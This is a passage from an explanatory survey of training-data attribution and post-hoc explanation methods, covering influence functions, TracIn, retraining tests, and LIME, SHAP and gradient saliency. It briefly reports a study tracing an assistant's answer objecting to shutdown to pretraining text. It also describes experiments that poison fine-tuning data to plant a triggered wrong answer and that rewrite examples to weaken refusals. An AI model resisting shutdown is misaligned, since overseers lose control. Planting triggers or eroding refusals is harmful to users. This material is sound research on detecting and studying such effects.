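
| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
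| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Correlations over so few removals are rough, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF, which is not the quantity people usually have in mind. They argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled or influential examples, and they are probably right. A high score supports a claim about small adjustments to this particular set of parameters, but not the claim that the model would have behaved differently if it had never seen the example. That may even suit someone who cares about one deployed model, since retraining from scratch yields a different network, but it doesn't show how the parameters came to have their values.

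### Large language models and the split by layer

For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, which is too many to store for a large network. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation called EK-FAC. They first replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related matrix that has no negative curvature. EK-FAC then treats different weight matrices as independent, so each has its own block of the Gauss-Newton Hessian and all entries outside these blocks are set to zero.

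Each block is still too big. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates the block using two much smaller tables, of 1 million and 16 million entries. One describes how the layer's input activations vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC uses these tables to find a set of directions in parameter space, then corrects the approximation by measuring how much the gradients actually vary along each direction. Inverting the result takes little compute.

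Grosse and colleagues checked the estimates against the PBRF, on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, an older method that approximates the inverse Hessian iteratively. Both did better than multiplying the gradients without any Hessian.

They then looked for the pretraining text behind particular answers. In one answer, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, talks to the crew who are about to leave it behind. For the smallest model, the top passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. No passage came close to accounting for an answer by itself, so the answers appear to have come from the combined effect of many texts. In eight queries whose scores they plotted, no passage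 reached an influence of 1, which would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7, and few exceeded 0.1.

Because EK-FAC has a separate block for each matrix, the influence score becomes a sum with one term per matrix, and adding the terms within a layer gives that layer's share. The same arithmetic can restrict the score to a chosen attention head. This is the closest that influence functions for large models come to identifying parameters. The split depends on the independence assumption, which can hide an example's influence. In the two-weight case, suppose w1 and w2 belong to different layers. The second training example, (0, 1), pushes only w2, and the test prediction depends only on w1. Treating the weights as independent gives that example an influence of exactly zero. But removing it changes the prediction by −1/3, because w2 moves and w1 has to readjust to keep fitting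 the third example.

The check against the PBRF is somewhat reassuring, since the PBRF doesn't make that assumption. But it tests only the total score, which can be nearly right even if the shares are wrong.

Influence was spread almost evenly over the layers of the largest model when averaged over 50 queries and the 500 most influential passages for each. But it was concentrated in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. Grosse and colleagues also recomputed the scores for one third of the layers at a time. In one query, the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" was followed by the completion "the Consumer Price Index". The top passages for the lower and upper thirds contained that phrase, while the middle third gave a passage about economic indicators in general.

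Grosse and colleagues take these patterns as insight into where the network stores generalisable information, which goes somewhat beyond what they calculated. A layer's share is large when extra training on the passage would move that layer's weights in a direction that matters for the answer. A layer could be essential for computing the answer and still have a small share if training on the passage would not change its weights. The calculation also treated the attention parameters as fixed, so it leaves out any influence through them.

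### Following the training path

Another family of methods uses the history of training as well as its end point. TracIn, from 2020, is the simplest. A gradient step on example z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η ∇L(z). To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on another example z′ by η times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up such products over saved checkpoints of the model:

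TracIn(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(z′, θₖ).

TracIn needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training has finished, but it ignores how later training changes the effect of an earlier step. SGD-influence includes this by multiplying the original displacement of the parameters by a factor I − ηₜHₜ for every later step t. If η times the curvature is 0.1 in some direction, a displacement in that direction shrinks by a tenth at each step, and about 35% of it is left after ten steps. Zhu and Cangelosi describe SOURCE as a hybrid of this kind of unrolling and the implicit differentiation behind influence functions. MAGIC differentiates the final prediction with respect to each example's weight, through the entire training run.

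In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare SGD-influence with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step, keeping everything else the same and running training to its end. The largest avoidable error they found came from the formula's assumption of plain gradient descent. Most modern models use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. They derived a version for AdamW, and the table shows how well each version's ranking of examples correlates with the true ranking.

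| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

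Most of the remaining error comes from treating each training step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and with the number of steps left until the end of training. Estimates are therefore least reliable for examples the model saw early. Deng and colleagues also estimate only the effect of leaving an example out of a single step. This differs from never training on the example, because a model usually sees it more than once.

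### A split by parameter, step and example

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) goes further and splits a prediction among individual parameters. Training changes the output in small steps. To get the change at each step, the method multiplies how far each parameter moved by how sensitive the output was to it during the move, then adds up the results. Each parameter's movement is a sum of contributions from the training examples, plus a term for weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. The final output therefore equals the output before training, plus the contribution of each example through each parameter at each step, plus the weight decay terms. The paper derives this for AdamW and accounts for how an example's gradient continues to affect later steps through the running averages.

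The network from the opening section, which outputs w1 × w2 for the input 1, illustrates this. Training on the single example moved w1 from 0 to 2 and w2 from 2.24 to 3, which raised the output from 0 to 6. Multiplying each small movement of w1 by the value of w2 at that point and adding up the results gives w1 a share of 5.01. The same calculation with the weights swapped gives w2 a share of 0.99. These shares sum to 6, whereas resetting one weight at a time to its starting value gave effects of 6 and 1.53, which sum to more than the output. The shares depend on the path the weights took during training. If w1 had moved all the way before w2 moved, the shares would have been 4.47 and 1.53, with the same final network.

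Eichin and colleagues first confirmed that the method's terms add up. When they measured the sensitivity at 100 points along each step, the sums reproduced every classification by three small networks. With only ten points, agreement fell to 75% for a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. This test checks only the arithmetic, because any correct way of dividing up the total would pass it.

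The second test was an intervention in which they ranked a digit classifier's parameters by importance and set all but the highest-ranked to zero, except in the output layer. At sparsities from 70% to 99%, accuracy was comparable to that of an established pruning method that retrains the network as it prunes, and the outputs stayed closer to the original ones. Retraining can itself change the outputs, so the comparison of outputs is a little unfair to the established method. The result supports the claim that the classifier can do without the low-ranked parameters as a group. It doesn't test whether a parameter's share of a single prediction is correct, because the ranking combined many predictions.

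They also transplanted layers from the modular-addition transformer, which had memorised its training data long before it learned to generalise. They copied its attention layer and first linear layer into a new model and initialised the rest at random. The new model generalised within about 200 training steps, without the usual period of memorisation, while the original had needed more than 1,900 steps to reach perfect test accuracy, so the copied layers evidently contain something that makes the task quick to learn. This is consistent with the scores, which had suggested that these layers formed before the outer layers adjusted, but the experiment tests that account of training and not the individual shares.

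The least successful test was the last, in which Eichin and colleagues retrained networks on random subsets of the data and checked whether the scores predicted the new outputs. For a network that separates two classes of photographs, the correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for both TracIn and another method, TRAK. On handwritten digits, TRAK did better except when the subsets left out only a tiny part of the data. Eichin and colleagues state that the framework is "not designed to provide causal explanations". It describes one training run exactly, and a run on different data would follow a different path.

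They applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, using 37 saved checkpoints. Updates to the feed-forward layers accounted for most of the improvement until about step 60,000, and attention layers became more important after that. They simulated one update per checkpoint with a new batch drawn from a similar mixture of languages, rather than tracing the original training examples.

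### Why a parameter's share is hard to interpret

A parameter can account for a large share of many examples' influence even though training hardly changes it. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) observed this in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, using a small network that sorts news articles by topic. Besides its word embeddings, the network had 21,222 parameters, of which 102 were biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted inputs. Summed over the training data, the gradients for the biases were slightly larger than those for all the other weights. Yet the biases changed only about a sixth as much during training, because different examples pushed them in opposite directions and the effects cancelled. When Yeh and colleagues left the biases out of TracIn, removing the examples it ranked highest and retraining had nearly twice the effect on the prediction.

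Effects can also cancel within a single parameter. In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) studied models that apply the same block of weights several times in a row. TracIn gives one score for the block, which they split exactly into one term for each pass. They point out that a total near zero may hide a helpful effect in early passes and a harmful one in later passes. The influence through a weight may therefore need to be measured separately for each use of the weight.

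More basically, each parameter's share of the change depends on how the model is written. The two-weight model outputs w1 × x1 + w2 × x2. The same function can be written as p × x1 + q × (x1 + x2), with q = w2 and p = w1 − w2. After training, p is 0 and q is 4/3. For the test input (1, 0), the output is p + q. Removing the third example and retraining leaves p at 0 and lowers q to 1, so the entire change of −1/3 comes from q. In the first version, all of it came from w1 and none from w2, even though q equals w2 both before and after the removal. These changes come from exact retraining, so approximation error can't explain the difference. Ablation also depends on how the model is written. Setting w2 to zero leaves this prediction unchanged, but setting q to zero lowers it by 4/3.

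The total score depends less on the choice of parameters. The undamped influence function gives −1/9 in both versions. With damping, the two versions no longer agree, and they also disagree when the score is a plain product of gradients. For the third example and this test input, the product of the loss gradient and the output gradient is −1/3 in the first version and −1 in the second. This difference is justified for methods that follow training, because gradient descent on p and q would take different steps from gradient descent on w1 and w2.

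An engineer can rewrite two successive linear maps without changing any output by multiplying the first matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by the inverse of that matrix. This changes the shares for single weights but, apart from the effect of damping, not those for whole layers, because it only redistributes terms within each layer's sum. There is less freedom to rewrite the weights in layers with a function such as ReLU after each neuron. One could insist on the coordinates in which the model was trained, since they have a special status in the history of the parameters.

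## Retraining tests of influential examples

An influence estimate is a prediction about how a model would behave if its training data were different. The direct way to test it is to change the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Like setting a weight to zero, this is an intervention, but it is made on the training set, so everything that depends on the data can change.

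Before running a retraining test, researchers must decide which examples to change and whether to delete them, repeat them or replace their content. They must also decide whether to start training from random weights or a saved checkpoint, and how many random seeds to use. If they make these choices after seeing the results, they can easily end up with a version of the test in which the chosen examples appear to matter.

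### Different tests define different influences

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define influence by three choices: the behaviour to measure (B), the change to the data, and the training process that turns this change into a new model. The influence of example k on a query q is then

I(q, k) = E[B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ)],

where θ stands for the original parameters, θₖ for the parameters after the change, and E for the average over any randomness. Two methods that make different choices can rank the same examples differently without either being wrong.

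Li and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a simple classifier, on small pictures of clothing. The classifier's loss has a single lowest point, so they could compute most of these influences almost exactly. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of examples and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Choice that varies | First version | Second version | Kendall's τ |
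|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss on the query | Lead of the correct class over its closest rival | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss on the query | Raw score (logit) of the correct class | 0.408 |
| Change to the data | Deleting the example | Adding a weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Change to the data | Deleting the example | Adding a weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One gradient step | Five gradient steps | 0.957 |
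| Training process | One gradient step | Re-optimising, by the influence formula | 0.043 |

In the last row, two reasonable meanings of "influence" give nearly unrelated rankings. So if a method based on single gradient steps ranks examples differently from influence functions, that alone is not evidence that either is inaccurate.

On a small neural network trained on photographs, even deleting examples and giving them extra weight produced unrelated rankings. The two changes ought to have opposite effects, but in roughly nine cases out of ten they moved the loss in the same direction. A likely reason is that further training changes the predictions whichever example the researchers alter, as Bae and colleagues found with networks whose training stops early.

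### Variation between random seeds

Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds can behave differently, so when one model is trained with some examples and another without them, the seeds alone may cause any difference between the two. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a 3-point drop after removing the examples is weak evidence that they mattered. With eight seeds for each version of the data, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the same drop is fairly convincing.

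Using the same seed for both runs removes some of this variation by fixing the starting weights, but deleting an example can still move later examples into different batches unless the researcher leaves its place empty. A comparison with everything else fixed shows the effect of deleting the example in one particular training run, while an average over seeds shows whether deleting it tends to have that effect.

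Small deletions are the hardest to test. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on 45,000 photographs, a fifth of them mislabelled, then retrained it without the examples that various methods ranked most harmful. Deleting the top 1% gave unstable results for every method. Deleting the 10% that TracIn ranked most harmful raised accuracy by 3.20 points when they had measured the model's behaviour by the correct class's raw score, but by only 1.06 points when they had used the loss. Deleting random examples lowered accuracy.

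### Corpora with and without a property

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one language model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property. They tested both models on pairs of sentences that differ only in that property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Where only the model trained on the full corpus passed, they took the removed sentences to be the source of the behaviour and checked whether influence methods ranked those sentences highly.

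The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, and had 125 or 356 million parameters. Their training text ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods on a sample of about five million sentences. GradSim compares gradients without a Hessian, TrackStar replaces the Hessian with statistics of the gradients, and K-FAC is a simpler form of EK-FAC. The baseline was BM25, a keyword search method.

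The table gives results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show what percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns ("himself") | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Words that need a negation or similar context ("anymore") | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
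| "There are" with a quantifier ("few", not "all") | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

Filtering brought accuracy close to or below chance for every property except "there are". That construction is easy to learn, and in a hand-checked sample the filter caught only 78% of its occurrences. The precision figures in the negation row are rough because they are based on only 33 sentence pairs.

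BM25 matched K-FAC on questions, did worse on "there are" and negation, and scored 100% on reflexive pronouns. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by how much higher each one scored for the correct test sentence than for the incorrect one. For a keyword search, that difference depends only on the pronoun, and the filter had used such pronouns to collect sentences.

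Many of the other sentences that K-FAC ranked highly are plausibly relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". But both models had trained on those sentences, so this experiment can't show whether the sentences mattered. Testing that would require training a model on a third corpus without them.

Facts were harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three phrasings of the question. They considered only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each such fact that the full model knew, they deleted the sentences naming both entities, as well as those naming just one, unless that entity was very common. Accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% on Common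 Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia.

These small falls are the net result of larger changes in both directions. On Wikipedia, the filtered model got 261 facts wrong that the full model had got right, but it also got 158 right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the gains occurred because deletions removed competing answers, so that with "Warsaw" gone, "Prague" can win as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance may also explain some changes in both directions, because they used a single seed and the two models in each pair saw their data in different orders, although they started from the same weights. Some of the 261 facts may therefore have been lost for reasons unrelated to the deleted sentences, and for those facts the influence methods would have had nothing to find.

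For the lost facts, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both entities on Common Corpus, and at most 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, and BM25 did worse than the influence methods. In K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. In a separate count, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Sentences naming only one entity count as misses, but the experiment had deleted some of them too, and frequent mentions of a name may well make a model more likely to give it as an answer.

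### Deleting the highest-ranked examples

Researchers can also delete the examples that an attribution method selects, then retrain the model. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which trained it to give a wrong answer when a certain kind of phrase appeared in a certain context. The model then gave the planted answer to 80.9% of test questions with that kind of phrase in that context. After they deleted the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest and retrained, the rate was 5.3%. Deleting all 500 planted examples instead brought it to 5.0%.

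About 84% of the examples in TracIn's top 10% were planted, so deleting that 10% left around 80 planted examples in the data, too few to produce the behaviour. Three other gradient-based methods found few planted examples, and deleting the examples they selected barely changed the rate of the behaviour. When Li and colleagues measured behaviour by the loss on the explanation instead of the raw score for the answer, TracIn picked out planted examples no better than chance.

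Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with false facts in *DATE-LM*. They picked 20 entities. In half of the training examples whose answer was one of these entities, they replaced the answer with a wrong one, such as Canada instead of Italy. They then selected test questions to which the fine-tuned model always gave the false answer, deleted the ten highest-ranked training examples for each entity and retrained the model. The table shows the percentage of these questions that still got the false answer.

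| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9 | 22.2 | 27.3 |
| Similarity of activations | 13.3 | 28.3 | 20.2 |
| Product of gradients | 17.0 | 24.1 | 32.5 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 12.7 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| LESS (gradients, designed for selecting fine-tuning data) | 12.4 | 14.8 | 23.0 |
| EK-FAC | 15.5 | 14.8 | – |

The starting rate was 100% because Jiao and colleagues selected only questions that always got the false answer. Each entity had about 60 false examples on average, so most remained after the deletion, yet the rate fell to a third or less in every case. Part of this fall probably doesn't depend on which examples they deleted, since a retrained model is unlikely to repeat every error of the first. Deleting random examples would show how large this part is, but the published results don't include that comparison. The averages over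 five runs don't show it either, because those runs are repeated answers from a retrained model, not new training runs.

The differences between methods are better evidence, because every method deleted the same number of examples. On the 8B model, the gap between 1% and 27% is hard to dismiss. On Pythia-1B, all the results lie between 12% and 18%, too close to rank the methods without more seeds.

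### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of intervening on the same selected examples. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on instructions and answers. They used EK-FAC to estimate how each example affected a model's tendency to admit that a question has no reliable answer. They then ranked the examples by this estimate, took 2.5% of the data from each end, and called these examples "helpful" or "harmful" according to their predicted effect. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order, and random sets of equal size served as controls.

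Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Replacing their answers worked much better. The models admitted ignorance more often when the new answers did, and less often when the new answers were confident. Both effects were larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples.

They repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests with OLMo2-7B. On one safety benchmark, WJB-Harmful, where a higher score means a safer model, it scored 79.2 with its training data unchanged. The table gives its scores after each change to the data.

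| Change to the selected examples | "Helpful" | "Harmful" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| Double the weight | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 88.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 33.4 | 47.1 | 34.6 |

Rewriting random examples to discourage refusal did almost as much damage as rewriting the "helpful" ones, so on this benchmark the new answers mattered far more than the choice of examples. The choice mattered more on HarmBench, where the score fell from 84.1 to 63.1 with random examples and to 41.6 with "helpful" ones. Rewriting the "helpful" examples to encourage refusal lowered the score on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that a model may wrongly refuse, from 51.6 to 25.2.

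Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can help find good places to intervene even when reweighting does little. That is reasonable, but it is different from claiming that the original examples caused the behaviour, because rewriting examples adds a new cause to the data. If a model stops refusing after people train it on compliant answers, those answers changed it, whatever had made it refuse before.

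Deleting the examples predicted to support refusal lowered the score by 0.8 points, compared with 2.9 points for deleting random ones. This direct test of the original examples therefore gave no sign that they mattered more than others. It doesn't prove that they had no effect, because the other 97.5% of the data and the base model's earlier training may be enough to produce refusals without them, which is the overdetermination problem again. Deletion worked so well for Li and colleagues' planted answers partly because those answers had no other source.

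### When evaluations disagree

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so many evaluations only check whether the top-ranked examples are ones a person would expect to matter. The two kinds of evaluation can give opposite results. Jiao and colleagues used a set of facts with known supporting examples and added thousands of irrelevant examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 placed 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS placed only 4% there. But when they deleted each method's top ten examples and retrained, the model got 39% of the facts right after BM25's deletions and only 29% after LESS's. The two smaller models showed the same pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

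Similarly, a training example can be obviously unsafe and still have little effect on what the model learns. On the same 8B model, similarity of activations separated unsafe from harmless examples almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.989 out of 1, against 0.627 for LESS. Yet deleting the 30 examples ranked highest by LESS led to fewer unsafe answers on all three benchmarks than deleting those ranked highest by similarity. On one benchmark, 55% of answers were unsafe after the LESS deletions, compared with 74% after the similarity deletions.

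Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that BM25 beats influence methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. The benchmarks differ in their text, questions and tasks, so nobody can tell why. Yu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts and varied one property of the data at a time. When they increased the number of documents per fact from one to 50, the share of supporting documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to less than 10%, and the share that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%.

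These declines, which they treat as failures of the methods, may partly reflect a difference between two definitions of influence. When 50 documents state the same fact, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so its leave-one-out influence is close to zero, but the benchmark still counts all 50 as sources.

Yu and colleagues also found two improvements. The first is to replace the usual loss for a token, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The gradient of the usual loss equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds. If p is 0.99, this factor is 0.01, so under the usual loss the words that state a well-learned fact contribute little to the score. The second improvement is to average the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, so that irrelevant words don't dilute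 the result. In one setting, a simple gradient method found 1% of the supporting documents with neither change, about a third with either change alone, and 100% with both.

They then deleted top-ranked documents from a separate collection of real facts and retrained with eight seeds. With the log-odds, the largest deletion lowered accuracy by 40% for TRAK, up from 8% with the original score. Also selecting the top tokens changed this by at most six points in either direction. The log-odds therefore helped in both evaluations, while selecting top tokens had a large effect only on retrieval. Retrieval benchmarks are useful for diagnosing a method, but a gain on them is not enough to show that the method has become better at finding causes.

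### From changed data to changed parameters

Suppose researchers fix the design of a retraining test beforehand and find that deleting the influential examples removes the behaviour across several seeds, while deleting random examples has little effect. This shows that the influential examples, as a group, affected the behaviour under that training procedure. It doesn't show which parameters caused the change in behaviour, because training on different data may change all of them.

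Comparing the parameters before and after retraining may not help identify which ones cause a prediction, as the network with two weights from the opening section shows. Its training example moves the weights from 0 and 2.24 to 2 and 3. Retraining from the same seed without the example leaves them at 0 and 2.24, so w1 differs by 2 and w2 by 0.76. Retraining from the other seed, again without the example, leaves them at 2.24 and 0, so w1 differs by 0.24 and w2 by 3. The output falls to 0 in both tests, so they measure the same influence for the example, but w1 differs more in the first and w2 in the second.

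Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both fine-tuned their language models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. This narrows the possibilities, because two models fine-tuned this way from the same base can differ only in the added parameters. But all of those may differ, and the behaviour also depends on the original weights. Finding out which changed parameters matter requires intervening on the parameters themselves, by copying some of them from one model to the other while holding the rest fixed.

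## Explanations computed from inputs and outputs

Many post-hoc explanations measure how a trained model's output for one input depends on that input's features, without changing the model or its training data. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and gradient saliency maps.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME approximates a complicated model near a single input with a much simpler one (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). It divides the input into recognisable parts, such as words or patches of an image. It then makes thousands of copies with random parts removed, by deleting words or greying out patches, and runs the model on each copy. Finally, it fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which parts are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula uses only a few parts, perhaps ten, and their coefficients are the explanation.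 A coefficient of 0.3 for a word means that its presence adds 0.3 to the formula's estimate of the probability of the class.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to input features. A feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over all orders in which the features could be added. The model still needs a value for each feature that has not yet been added. In principle, SHAP averages the output over the values these features could take given the ones already known, but in practice it usually fills them in from other data points, as if the features were independent.

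With 20 features there are about a million subsets, so a version called Kernel SHAP tries only some of them and finds the scores with a weighted linear fit, much as LIME does. The weights in this fit force the linear formula to match the model exactly when all features are present and when none are. The scores therefore add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have this property and two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

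Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3), and a missing feature counts as 0. The output is 1, and removing either feature lowers it to 0, so SHAP gives each feature 0.5. LIME also gives each feature 0.5 if it equally weights the four versions of the input made by keeping or removing each feature. But LIME's fitted formula has a constant of −0.25, so it predicts 0.75 for the original input instead of 1.

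### Gradients

A gradient saliency map shows, for each pixel, how steeply a class's score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used such maps to highlight the areas of an image that distinguish its class. Software calculates the gradient by working backwards from the score through the network's weights.

In the example with the smaller of two numbers, the gradient is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, because changing the 3 a little has no effect. Gradients can also miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

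Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the change in the input. Between 0 and 2 the average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in the output. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, integrated gradients gives the two inputs scores of 1 and 0, while SHAP gives each 0.5. The researchers discuss this case and say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

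### Interventions on inputs

All of these methods intervene on the model's input. LIME and SHAP set features to chosen values and run the same model again, and a gradient is the limit of the effect per unit of change as the change gets smaller. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (Li, Tran and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's causal effect on a prediction through a similar experiment, comparing the predicted probabilities when the feature is set to 1 and to 0 while all other features are held at chosen values. Interventions give stronger evidence than the similarity between activations that retrieval methods rely on, which is only an association.

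But changing a feature may change the prediction without changing the outcome in the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) uses the standard example of ice cream sales and drownings. Raising the sales figure changes the output of a model that predicts drownings from sales, but selling more ice cream does not cause drownings. Cheng, Xu and colleagues prove in the paper that, under strong conditions, a feature's average effect on the predictions is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data precisely, there must be no unobserved variables, and no feature may be a consequence of the outcome.

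All these experiments keep every weight fixed and compare inputs, so they support claims about inputs.

### Two networks that agree on every input

Networks A and B each have two identical hidden units that compute ReLU(x). Each network multiplies the units' activations by its output weights and adds the results. The output weights are 2 and 0 in network A, and 1 and 1 in network B. Both networks therefore compute 2 × ReLU(x) and agree on every input. For the input 1, each hidden unit outputs 1, and zeroing one output weight at a time gives these results:

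| Network | Output weights | Original output | First weight zeroed | Second weight zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Relative to zero, the first weight contributes 2 in network A and 1 in network B. Both networks give the same output for every input, so a researcher who can only choose inputs and read outputs cannot distinguish them. LIME with the same random copies will fit the same formula to both, and SHAP will give both the same scores. The contribution of each weight therefore cannot be identified from this evidence, including by any later analysis of the scores.

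As with the two-weight network, the starting values can determine which version training produces. If training adjusts only the output weights, using one example with input 1 and target 2, both weights always change by the same amount. They end at 2 and 0 if they start at 1 and −1, but at 1 and 1 if they both start at 0.

Gradient methods use the weights as well as the inputs and outputs, because their calculation runs through the hidden units, but they still cannot distinguish network A from network B. The gradient at input 1 is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 in network A and 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 in network B. The gradients match because a gradient with respect to the input depends only on the function, and the two networks compute the same function. Integrated gradients match for the same reason.

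Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and argue that every attribution method should have it, since otherwise the scores could reflect unimportant aspects of a model. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) extends the requirement to scores for pairs of features, and notes that two networks may represent the same function but differ greatly in their first layer. The requirement is sensible for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the input, but it excludes the details needed to tell which weights produced the output.

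A method that breaks the axiom can still fail to identify the weights. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. A third network with output weights 3 and −1 also computes 2 × ReLU(x), but Guided Backpropagation sets the −1 to zero and gives the input a score of 3 instead of 2. The score therefore depends on how the network is built, but it would still be 3 if the two weights were swapped, and it is 2 for both A and B.

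Multiplying each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight would distinguish A from B, giving 2 and 0 for A, and 1 and 1 for B. However, this scores the weights instead of the input features.

### Randomising the parameters

An explanation of a trained model should at least change when someone destroys what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps for this by replacing trained weights with random ones. In one version, they randomised layers successively from the output layer down until the whole network was random. In another, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They compared the new saliency maps with the originals on networks ranging from small digit classifiers to Inception v3, a large image classifier.

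| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score for each pixel | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs changed, but outlines remained |
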